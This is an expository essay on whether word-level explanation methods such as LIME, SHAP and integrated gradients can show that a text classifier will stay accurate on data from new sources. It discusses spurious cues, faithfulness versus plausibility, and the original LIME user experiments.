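# Whether word-level explanations can validate a text classifier's generalisation beyond held-out data

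## Held-out tests, word-level explanations and the claim that links them

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. Classifiers sort email into spam and ordinary mail, flag abusive comments, and mark film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and news articles as genuine or fake. Developers usually train a classifier on texts that already carry labels rather than write its rules by hand. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those labels. The trained classifier usually gives each label a probability, such as 0.9 for "spam", and picks the most probable label.

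Before relying on a text classifier, people want to know how well it will do on new texts. The usual evidence is its score on labelled examples that the developers set aside. Since 2016, many researchers have recommended that a person also look at the words that drove individual predictions and judge whether they make sense as reasons for the label. Whether this check can predict accuracy on text from a new source is contested.

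### What a held-out test measures

To test a classifier, a developer splits the labelled examples at random, often putting 80% into a training set and 20% into a test set. The test examples are called held-out data. They come from the same source as the training examples, but the algorithm learns only from the training set. The developer then compares the classifier's labels on the test set with the true ones. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. Many papers instead report F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that should have been flagged) with recall (the share of texts that should have been flagged that were).

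A good held-out score shows that a classifier has learned something that carries over to new examples, rather than only memorising its training examples. But a random split leaves the same accidental patterns in the training and test sets. If a feature happens to go with a label throughout the collection, a classifier that relies on it will score well in the test. Such a feature is a spurious cue, or shortcut, if it doesn't predict the label in the data where people will use the model. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, name dialect markers among the cues that standard training often exploits, which reduces accuracy on other data.

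ISOT, a widely used collection of news articles, shows how strong a shared cue can be. Its genuine articles all come from Reuters, and its fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026) audited the collection in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* and found the tag "(Reuters)" in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that used only this tag would correctly label about 99.6% of the collection, and about the same share of any random fifth of it, without any information about whether a story is true.

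A larger test set would not help if two rules, one based on an article's content and the other on its publisher's habits, give the same label to every text the source produces. Both rules will be equally accurate on every sample from that source, and a bigger sample only estimates that accuracy more precisely. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes.

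That second test used out-of-domain data, which for text means examples of the same task from a different source, topic, period or population of writers than the training data. From here on, "generalisation" means maintaining accuracy on such data, unless held-out data are specified.

The two kinds of test can disagree wildly. Verma removed the Reuters tag, the subject labels and the duplicate articles from ISOT, then trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on some topics and tested it on others. On held-out articles from the training topics its F1 was 0.9995. On the new topics it was 0.2592. Part of that fall is a matter of where the classifier draws its line: only 12% of the new articles were fake, the model called almost everything fake, and the best possible cut-off, chosen afterwards, would have brought F1 back to 0.80. A harder test used LIAR, a separate collection of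 short political statements with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Verma tried DistilBERT and two simpler classifiers on it, and none did as well as a rule that always answers "real", which is right 56% of the time. (LIAR's statements average 18 words or so and ISOT's articles over 400, so the format changed along with the source.)

Length itself can be the cue. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a multilingual language model on a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and genuine ones 35. The model reached an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles. On a second Urdu collection, where both classes run to about 165 words, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although only half were. This is what one would expect of a model that had learned to call long articles fake. (Haroon gives the macro F1, the average over the two classes, as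 0.005. The counts imply roughly 0.33, and 0.005 would fit the score for the genuine class alone. Either way the model did no better than chance.)

Out-of-domain tests also miss a model's reliance on a cue if that cue still predicts the label in the new data. When Verma trained DistilBERT on earlier ISOT articles and tested it on later ones, it kept an F1 of 0.992 because the publishers had not changed their house style. A developer who ran only this chronological split would have been reassured about a model that was useless on LIAR.

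Developers also often have to decide whether to release a classifier without labelled examples from the places where people will use it. Verma advises them to make no statement about generalisation unless they have tested the classifier on shifted data. People who argue for word-level explanations start from the hope that these developers have a better option.

### How the methods score words

A word-level explanation, also called a feature attribution, gives each word in a text a score for how much it pushed the classifier towards its prediction. The simplest classifiers, such as linear models, add up one weight per word, and these weights serve as the scores. Neural networks combine words in ways that a single weight per word cannot capture, so researchers have devised methods to estimate the scores.

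*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the best-known method for producing word-level explanations. LIME runs the classifier many times and doesn't need access to its internals. For the review "I hate this movie", it works as follows.

1. The program picks at random how many words to delete, then which ones, and produces a shortened text such as "I this movie" or "I hate". It repeats this thousands of times (5,000 by default).
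2. It runs the classifier on every shortened text and records the probability of the label in question.
3. It gives each shortened text a weight, larger the closer the text is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word, using at most K words. The coefficients of that model are the explanation.

If the probability of "unfavourable" drops whenever "hate" is missing and hardly moves otherwise, "hate" gets a large coefficient and the other words get coefficients near zero. In symbols, LIME looks for

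$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here *x* is the original text, *f* the classifier, *g* a candidate from the set *G* of linear models, *z* a shortened text, and *z′* a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain in it. The penalty Ω is zero if *g* uses no more than K words and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so the program first selects K words with the lasso, a regression technique that drives most coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 6 when they asked people to choose between two classifiers, and to 10 when they asked them to mark words for removal.

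The closeness weight, or kernel, is

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

where *D* is a distance between the two texts and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what this amounts to in the released software. If a text has *d* distinct words and the program deletes *s* of them, then *D* equals 1 − √(1 − *s/d*), and the default σ² is 0.125. A text that has lost half its words therefore counts about 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters counts about 0.14. Only the number of deletions matters. Dropping "not" and dropping "the" leave a text equally close to the original, whatever they do to its meaning.

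Nobody has a principled way to choose σ, and the choice can reverse a word's apparent effect. Mardaoui and Garreau show a case in which the word "came" counts against the prediction when σ is small and in favour of it when σ is larger.

Each explanation covers a single text, and a reviewer has time to read only a few. LIME therefore includes a procedure, called submodular pick, for choosing which ones to show. It scores each word by how much weight it carries across all the explanations, then selects texts one at a time, each time taking the text whose explanation adds new words with the highest total score. This shows the reviewer a wider range of the classifier's behaviour with less repetition.

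Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its SHAP method on them. Suppose two words in a text, A and B, affect a classifier's output, which is 0.5 with neither word, 0.8 with A alone, 0.6 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Shapley values are calculated by adding the words one at a time, in each possible order. Adding A first raises the output from 0.5 to 0.8, and adding it second raises the output from 0.6 to 0.9. The gain is 0.3 both times, so A scores 0.3. B adds 0.1 in either position, so it scores 0.1. The scores sum to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9.

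Averaging over orders makes a difference once words overlap. Change the output with both words to 0.8, so that B adds nothing when A is already there. A's gains are then 0.3 and 0.2, which average to 0.25, and B's are 0.1 and 0, which average to 0.05. The general formula for word *i* in a text with word set *F* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr),$$

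where *f*(*S*) is the output when only the words in *S* are present. Twenty words already give over a million subsets, so in practice programs sample them. Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties, among them that the scores account for the whole output, and that if a model changes so that a word contributes more, its score does not go down. LIME fits the same additive mould, but its kernel is a rule of thumb. With a different kernel, which favours texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty, the same kind of regression yields the Shapley values.

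Gradient methods look inside the network instead of deleting words. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if those numbers moved slightly. A word with a steep gradient gets a high score. This breaks down where the output has levelled off, because a decisive word can then have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method starts from a baseline that stands for no information (for text, usually embeddings of all zeros), moves in small steps to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

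$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here *x′* is the baseline and *i* runs over the numbers in the embeddings. Adding the results for all the numbers in a word's embedding gives that word's score. As with Shapley values, the scores sum to a known total, the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

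These methods can disagree. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four of them on the same film review and classifier in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. A gradient score ranked the word "eastwood" as the most important in the sentence, LIME and another gradient variant ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. Some of this disagreement is error, and some reflects different notions of importance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole change in output to the first input because it is the smaller one, while Shapley values split the change evenly between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

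### Plausible and faithful explanations

A word-level explanation is plausible if a person would accept the highlighted words as reasons for the label, and faithful if they are the words the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two properties separate because many papers had conflated them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that convinces the reader, regardless of whether the model is correct or the explanation is faithful.

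An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. *LIME - Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2016), a blog post that accompanied the LIME paper, gives an example of one that is faithful but not plausible. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity gave one post a 0.57 probability of atheism. The explanation attributed 0.14 and 0.12 of that to "Host" and "NNTP", two words from the message header that nobody would offer as reasons. Removing both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, as expected from the scores, which showed that the classifier was using them.

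Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful by imagining a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights can look plausible on correct predictions, but they have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. People using the system would still make better decisions, because the punctuation marks would alert them to errors. So neither a reader's approval nor a reader's improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because people who could tell how the model worked would not need the explanation.

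Faithfulness therefore needs a different kind of test. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on transparent classifiers that used at most ten words per text, so they knew which words it should find, and it found over 90% of them. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives sensible scores for linear models and simple decision trees. These are easy cases, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation for a model that is strongly non-linear even close to the text in question. With large networks, researchers often delete the top-scoring words and check whether the prediction changes, but it may change merely because the altered text is unlike anything in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to remain out of reach and call for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

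### The claim in two strengths

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, starts from the weakness of held-out tests. It says, "Evaluation on validation data may not correspond to performance 'in the wild'," and the blog post warns that cross-validation accuracy, an average over several held-out splits, "can be very misleading". The paper proposes that, alongside such scores, people inspect explanations and judge them using what they already know about the subject. This proposal contains two claims, one stronger than the other.

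The weak claim is that odd explanations expose a bad model. If a faithful explanation gives a high score to a word with no lasting connection to the label, the classifier relies on a pattern that may not hold in other data, whatever its held-out score. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's identification number was heavily correlated with the outcome, a flaw that is hard to spot in the raw data but obvious once the number appears in an explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a classifier of question types treated "charles" as a trigger for yes-or-no questions. In Verma's linear model for ISOT, the strongest evidence for "fake" included "video", "getty" and "featured", and the strongest evidence for "real" included "said" and the names of weekdays. None of these words bears on truth, and the same type of model ranked LIAR's statements barely better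 than chance.

The strong claim is that sensible explanations justify expecting a classifier to generalise. The LIME paper comes close to making this claim in places. It says that an explanation highlighting natural-looking regions of an image "enhances trust in the classifier", and after an experiment with simulated users it calls trust judgements based on LIME "good indicators of generalization". Those simulated users could recognise every untrustworthy feature because the researchers had planted the features and built that knowledge in.

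The weak and strong claims justify different decisions. Under the weak claim, a developer who sees "Host" near the top of the list can reject the classifier or clean the data, but can't conclude anything from a list without odd words. Under the strong claim, a list without odd words is itself a reason to release the classifier on text from sources nobody has tested it on. This requires explanations to provide information about generalisation that the held-out score doesn't. If they do, then among classifiers with equal held-out accuracy, those with more sensible explanations should, on average, keep more of that accuracy on out-of-domain data.

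## What a sensible explanation can and cannot establish

Suppose a developer reads the explanations for ten reviews, finds words such as "terrible" and "delightful" at the top of each list, and concludes that the classifier will also work on reviews from another website. This conclusion rests on five premises:

- The explanations are faithful, so the classifier really did rely on those words.
- The ten reviews are typical of the rest.
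- The developer can tell a stable cue from a spurious one.
- The words go with the same labels on the other website.
- Nothing that word scores cannot show, such as the length of a text or the order of its words, makes much difference to accuracy there.

A classifier can generalise even if one of these premises is false. But then the explanations were not a good reason to expect it.

### What a score reveals about the model

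Researchers have measured failures of faithfulness by planting cues in training data. Theory also suggests that a score calculated exactly as defined may not show whether changing the word would change the prediction, which is usually what the reviewer wants to know.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are "complete" and "linear", which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to a known total. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

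A model with a single numerical feature shows where the trouble comes from. Completeness alone fixes the score at

$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X),$$

where *f*(*x*) is the output for the input in question and the second term is the average output over a set of baseline inputs, μ. The slope of *f* near *x* does not appear in this formula. If we leave the curve alone near *x* and bend it somewhere far away, the average moves and the score moves with it, although the model treats inputs near *x* exactly as before. A rising curve and a falling one can have the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to many features. Take any two kinds of local behaviour that a reviewer might want to tell apart, such as "sensitive to this feature" and "insensitive to it". If the model class is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, it contains models of both kinds with the same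 score. So for a reviewer who goes by the score alone, the chance of recognising one behaviour plus the chance of recognising the other, each for the least favourable model, cannot exceed 1. Tossing a coin does as well.

That is a worst case, and the methods might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

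The implications for text are less clear. The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, whereas a word is either present or absent. It also does not apply to linear models, and the experiments included no text. Still, averaging can mislead with words too. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.5 with neither of two words, 0.8 with either one alone, and 0.5 with both. Adding either word raises the output by 0.3 if the other is absent and lowers it by 0.3 if the other is present. These effects average to zero, so both words have a Shapley value of zero. A reviewer could not infer from this that the classifier ignores the words, because deleting either one from the full text would change the output.

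Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature many times and recording what the model does. They prove that this can detect a dependence of a given size with any desired probability short of certainty, provided there are enough runs and a limit on how fast the output can change.

Explanations can also change when a classifier is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider strongly correlated features, which equally good models can rank in opposite orders. They proved that no ranking of such features can simultaneously reflect each trained model, stay the same when the developer retrains with a different random seed, and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. Their rankings are of a feature's overall importance rather than its importance in one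 text, but the same thing could happen with two words that nearly always occur together. One training run might put most of the weight on a publisher's tag and the next on an innocent word that accompanies it. Each explanation would be right about its own copy of the classifier, but a developer would learn little from it about the next copy.

### How far a few texts represent the rest

If a cue occurs in 1% of texts, the chance that ten random texts all lack it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With thirty texts the chance is still 74%, and a reviewer would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once. A cue that rare can hardly affect the held-out score, but it may be much more common elsewhere. For example, a phrase that appears in 1% of one site's reviews might be part of the standard footer on another.

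Reviewers also have to generalise about the words they do see. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) tested how well such generalisations hold up. They used a neural network that correctly labelled 95.6% of test sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and calculated SHAP scores on a scale from −1 to 1. In one sentence, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. From these scores, a reviewer might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the network gives high scores to strongly positive words and ignores function words such as "for" and "the".

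Zhou and colleagues turned both conclusions into precise rules and tested them on other sentences. The first rule, that words people had rated as more positive than "memorable" score 0.48 or higher, held for only 3.1% of those words. To make it hold 90% of the time, they had to extend the range down to −0.01, which reduces the rule to little more than the claim that positive words rarely count against a favourable label. The second rule, that function words score within 0.05 of zero, held only 64% of the time.

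Reading more explanations was of limited help. Zhou and colleagues simulated a reviewer who expects a word's score to rise with its positivity and uses the inspected sentences only to set the thresholds. After one, ten and thirty random sentences, this reviewer's rule about positive words held for 63%, 71% and 66% of the words it covered. A second simulated reviewer had no expectations and recorded only the range that contained the middle 90% of the scores. That rule improved from 45% to 75% and then 82%, but mostly because the range widened. After thirty sentences, about 74% of all words, positive or not, would have fitted it.

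Thirty sentences chosen by submodular pick, LIME's procedure for selecting varied texts, showed the reviewer words that made up 57% of the test text, against 51% for thirty chosen at random. But rules about those words held less often (73% against 78%), because the procedure under-represents common words.

A developer can avoid much of this by having a program explain every held-out text and tabulate the results. Zhou and colleagues did something similar with 300 sentences in about three hours, and produced nine rules that were right 89% of the time on fresh sentences, but random scores would have satisfied the rules about 74% of the time. Texts from the old source also can't be a representative sample of the new one, however many the developer explains.

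### Telling a stable cue from a spurious one

Once reviewers know which words a classifier relies on, they have to decide which are legitimate. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that none are legitimate in tasks that require understanding language. Their example is the word "amazing", which is more common in favourable film reviews. Negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse its effect, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They define a competency problem as a task in which, given any single word, all labels are equally likely, and they count any departure from this in a data set as an artefact.

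They also model how artefacts arise. Imagine an annotator who makes up examples and, whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, discards the example with probability *r* and thinks of another. The word will then appear with the favoured label with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If the annotator discards half of these examples, *p* is 2/3 instead of 1/2. Collecting more data the same way does not lower *p*, and it makes the imbalance easier to detect.

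Gardner and colleagues looked for such imbalances in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A great many words failed their statistical test, including some very ordinary ones. The strongest evidence for "neither" came from "for" and "to". To check whether models learn these associations, they gave a trained network one word at a time. It gave "follows" about 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most closely tied to that label than for the 50 least closely tied. They admit that single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect may be different in whole sentences. This kind of cue is a problem for human reviewers, who would probably dismiss "for" and "to" as harmless filler.

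If every correlation between a word and a label is spurious, a list of sensible words is as bad a sign as a list of odd ones, and the strong claim fails. But Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" helps if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately rather than to test whether a machine understands language. Someone who wants accuracy on new data needs to know which correlations will last.

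Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that we need to separate informativeness from invariance. A word is informative if its presence changes the probability of a label. The label is invariant to the word if replacing the word would not change the correct label. In "the pizza was amazing", "pizza" may be informative as well as "amazing", because reviewers happen to like pizza. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence favourable, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it unfavourable.

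Eisenstein builds a small grammar that generates reviews of pizza and sushi, with a number α that sets how strongly reviewers prefer pizza. A pizza review is favourable with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 80% when α is 0.6. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, with α at −0.6, it is 20%, although no word has changed its meaning. Conversely, if negated and plain statements are equally common among favourable and unfavourable reviews, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one flips the sentiment.

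Eisenstein argues that word frequencies vary more between domains than word meanings do, so a correlation like the one between "pizza" and the label is unlikely to transfer. Word counts cannot separate "pizza" from "amazing", since both are informative, so telling them apart takes knowledge of the task. I think this is the best theoretical reason to have a person look at the words, because the person has knowledge that the labelled data lack.

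Some words are hard to class as either relevant or spurious. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish a word's necessity, which is how likely the label is to change if we replace the word, from its sufficiency, which is how likely the label is to appear if we add the word to a text that lacks it. A director's name is low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a classifier should use it together with the words around it. A high importance score for "not" is therefore compatible with a model that handles negation correctly and with one that labels every text containing "not" unfavourable.

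Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, defend relying on default meanings more generally. Texts leave most of their context unstated, so a reader told only that someone received a gift can reasonably assume that the person is happy. Removing such assumptions from a model would remove useful knowledge along with the artefacts.

### Words that change sides

A reviewer may correctly judge that a word supports the label in the texts at hand, but the word may still mislead the classifier on other texts. *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (Turney, 2002) gives the example of "unpredictable", which is a complaint about a car's steering but can be praise for a film's plot. The figures below are invented and assume equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

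| | Car reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews that contain "unpredictable" | 20% | 3% |
| Positive reviews that contain it | 2% | 15% |
| How often "negative" is right when the word appears | 91% | 17% |
| Word's weight towards "negative" in a model trained on car reviews | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The third row follows from the first two: 20/(20 + 2) is 91%, and 3/(3 + 15) is 17%. The weight is the natural logarithm of 20/2, which is how a naive Bayes classifier, a simple linear model, would score the word's presence. For film reviews, the weight should be −1.61, the logarithm of 3/15. But nobody has retrained the model, so its weight is still 2.30, and an explanation that reports this weight is faithful. A reviewer who thinks of cars will also find it sensible. If the word always decided the label, it would cause errors on 7.5% of all film reviews, which would not ruin a classifier,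 though a few dozen such words might.

Real vocabularies do shift like this. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) examined annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008 and found that almost three-quarters of the words a widely used general dictionary lists as negative were not typically negative in a financial context. These words include "tax", "board" and "liability", according to a summary from NDIGI at the University of Notre Dame. Someone with no background in finance might well accept "liability" as a sign of bad news.

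Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, estimated the sentiment of words from the words they appear near, in 250 Reddit communities and in 150 years of English. "Soft" has a very different sentiment among sports fans than among collectors of toy animals. Over the 150 years, more than 5% of the words that carry sentiment switched between positive and negative, including "terrific", which used to be strongly negative. Most did not switch, so a reviewer who expects "horrible" to remain a bad sign will usually be right. Such expectations are most likely to be wrong with specialised subjects and close-knit groups.

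A word can also lose its predictive value even if its meaning stays the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) points out that negation words are associated with contradictions in sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

### What word scores leave out

A word-level explanation has no score for the length of a text. If a classifier labels long articles as fake, as Haroon's Urdu model apparently did, deleting any one word shortens the article only slightly. The method will tend to give many words a small score each, and the reviewer will see a list of ordinary words. The scores also don't show whether the cut-off between labels suits the new data. An unsuitable cut-off was part of the reason DistilBERT did poorly on new topics in Verma's test.

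LIME and SHAP remove words but never rearrange them, so they can also miss a model's indifference to word order. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but "The doctor paid the actor" does not, although it uses the same words. Joshi and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on sentence pairs and tested it on HANS, a set of pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. It was right on 99.2% of the pairs in which the second sentence followed and on 12.9% of those in which it did not. The model seems to have treated shared words as proof, and none of those words would look out of place in an explanation. (The size of the gap partly reflects grammar that was rare in the training data. On pairs with many shared words from the original collection, BERT was right on 82.5% of those in which the second sentence did not follow.)

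Combinations of words can hide a similar fault. Schwartz and Stanovsky imagine a training set of four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can fit these texts perfectly by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four pairs. A model that memorises the pairs will call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good". Suppose it outputs 0.5 for any text without a memorised pair. In "very good", each word then has a Shapley value of 0.25, which looks like a reasonable account of a favourable review.

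Explanations of texts from the old source also cannot show how a classifier handles words that are missing from that source. A linear classifier trained on car reviews has no weight for "miscast", and no explanation of a car review can reveal this. The word may have appeared in a pretrained network's earlier training data, but explanations of car reviews still cannot show how it affects the network's output.

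### Why odd words are stronger evidence than sensible ones

Bayes' rule shows how far a reviewer should change their mind after looking at the highlights. Suppose that half of all candidate classifiers are good, in the sense that they would keep their accuracy on the new data, and that the highlights look sensible for 95% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. These figures are invented, but they make the asymmetry easy to see:

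$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{sensible})=\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.70}\approx0.58$$

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{odd})=\frac{0.5\times0.05}{0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.30}\approx0.14$$

Sensible highlights raise the probability only from 50% to 58%, because most bad classifiers in this example also pass the check, while odd highlights lower it to 14%. For sensible highlights to raise it from 50% to 90%, only about 11% of bad classifiers could pass. Reading more explanations of the same classifier may not help, because a model that relies on length or misreads "unpredictable" can produce sensible highlights every time.

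The check also loses value if developers use it as a target. A developer who deletes every odd word and retrains until the list looks right will end up with a sensible list whether or not the classifier is good. If good and bad classifiers pass equally often, a classifier that had a 50% probability of being good before the check still has a 50% probability after passing it.

Odd words are strong evidence against a classifier only if good classifiers rarely have them. The film-review network that Zhou and colleagues studied was very accurate on held-out sentences, yet more than a third of its function words had scores that were not close to zero. This was partly because SHAP's deletions made sentences ungrammatical, and the network associated bad grammar with negative sentiment. If only 75% of good classifiers looked sensible and the other figures stayed the same, odd highlights would lower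 the probability that a classifier is good from 50% to 45%. A reviewer who finds an odd word should therefore check how many predictions depend on it before rejecting the classifier.

### The best case for the inference

Supporters of explanations can accept much of this and still defend a more careful check. A program can explain every held-out text instead of ten. An expert on the new source can judge the words, and would know that "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller. If the developer's main worry is that the classifier relies on a particular cue, such as a publisher's tag, faithful explanations of texts that contain the tag can remove most of that worry. How much this raises confidence depends on how large the worry was compared with the others.

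Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, make the bolder argument that explaining something requires understanding it first. They reason that producing a good explanation is harder than choosing a label, so a system that explains well should also classify robustly. They cite several studies in which models that learned to predict and explain together relied less on spurious correlations. They propose that benchmarks should require systems to reproduce both labels and human rationales, the words that annotators mark as reasons for a label.

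This argument is most convincing for systems that learn to produce explanations as part of their task. It does not carry over easily to LIME or SHAP, where a separate program calculates the scores and the classifier has not performed a harder task. Schlegel and colleagues also acknowledge that overlap with human rationales measures plausibility, not faithfulness. One part of a network could learn to mark the right words while another part chooses the label.

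A system that both predicts and explains has usually learned both tasks from one source. Comparing its rationales with human ones on held-out texts from that source is another held-out test, and the system may pass it using word associations that fail elsewhere. For example, a system that learned from car reviews to mark "unpredictable" as a criticism would match the human rationales on other car reviews, but could fail on film reviews, where the word is often praise.

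## Experiments in which people chose and repaired classifiers

To test directly whether people can judge a classifier by its explanations, researchers show them the explanations, record their decisions, and measure the classifiers' accuracy on text from another source. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, and their experiments remain the main evidence for judging classifiers this way.

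### A classifier that relied on message headers

The experiments used the same newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity as the "Host" and "NNTP" example. A support vector machine used the words in each post to predict which group it came from, and classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly. To test whether it had learned anything about religion, the researchers collected 819 web pages from atheist sites and 819 from Christian ones. It classified only 57.3% of these pages correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

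LIME's explanations gave high scores to words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts came from the atheism group. According to the blog post *LIME*, it also occurred in almost 20% of the held-out posts, only two of them Christian. A classifier that treated the word as a sign of atheism was therefore nearly always right on held-out posts that contained it. The cue was useless on websites, which have no such headers. When the headers were deleted, the classifier relied instead on the names of people who posted often.

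These cues are easy to miss without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that many researchers had published classifiers for this task without realising that they would not generalise. In an earlier study they cite, participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and still did not notice what was wrong with the data. A cue like "Posting" rarely causes mistakes on the held-out posts, because nearly all of those that contain it really are atheist, but an explanation of a correct prediction can expose it.

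### Choosing between two classifiers

The researchers then removed by hand many of the features that would not carry over to other texts, and trained a second classifier on the rest with the same algorithm.

| | Held-out posts | Web pages | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% | 36.7 |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% | 19.6 |

Someone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the original classifier, which is the worse of the two on web pages. To test whether explanations lead to a better choice, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each worker saw six posts with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, each limited to six words, and then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

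The experiment had four conditions with 100 workers each. Two used LIME, and two used a simpler "greedy" method, which deletes the most influential words one after another until the prediction changes. For each method, the program chose the six posts either at random or by submodular pick, LIME's procedure for selecting varied texts.

With LIME and submodular pick, 89% of the workers chose the cleaned classifier, compared with 68% with the greedy method and random posts. The figures for the other two conditions were 75% and 80%. *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, by the co-author Singh, also highlights the 89% result. Guessing would give 50%, and with 100 workers the standard error is between three and five points, so even the weakest condition was clearly better than chance.

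Submodular pick probably helped because it favours words that influence predictions in many texts, as header words do. It would help much less with a cue that appears in only a few posts.

This is good evidence for the weak claim that odd explanations expose a bad model. The workers had no labelled web pages and no training in the subject, yet most avoided a mistake they would have made by relying on the held-out scores.

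The experiment is much weaker evidence for the strong claim that sensible explanations justify expecting a classifier to generalise. All 400 workers judged the same two classifiers, so the experiment sampled many people but only one pair of models. Testing whether sensible explanations go with better generalisation requires many classifiers, including pairs in which neither has a glaring fault. The workers also had to choose one of the two, even if they thought both were poor, and nobody asked them how accurate the better one would be.

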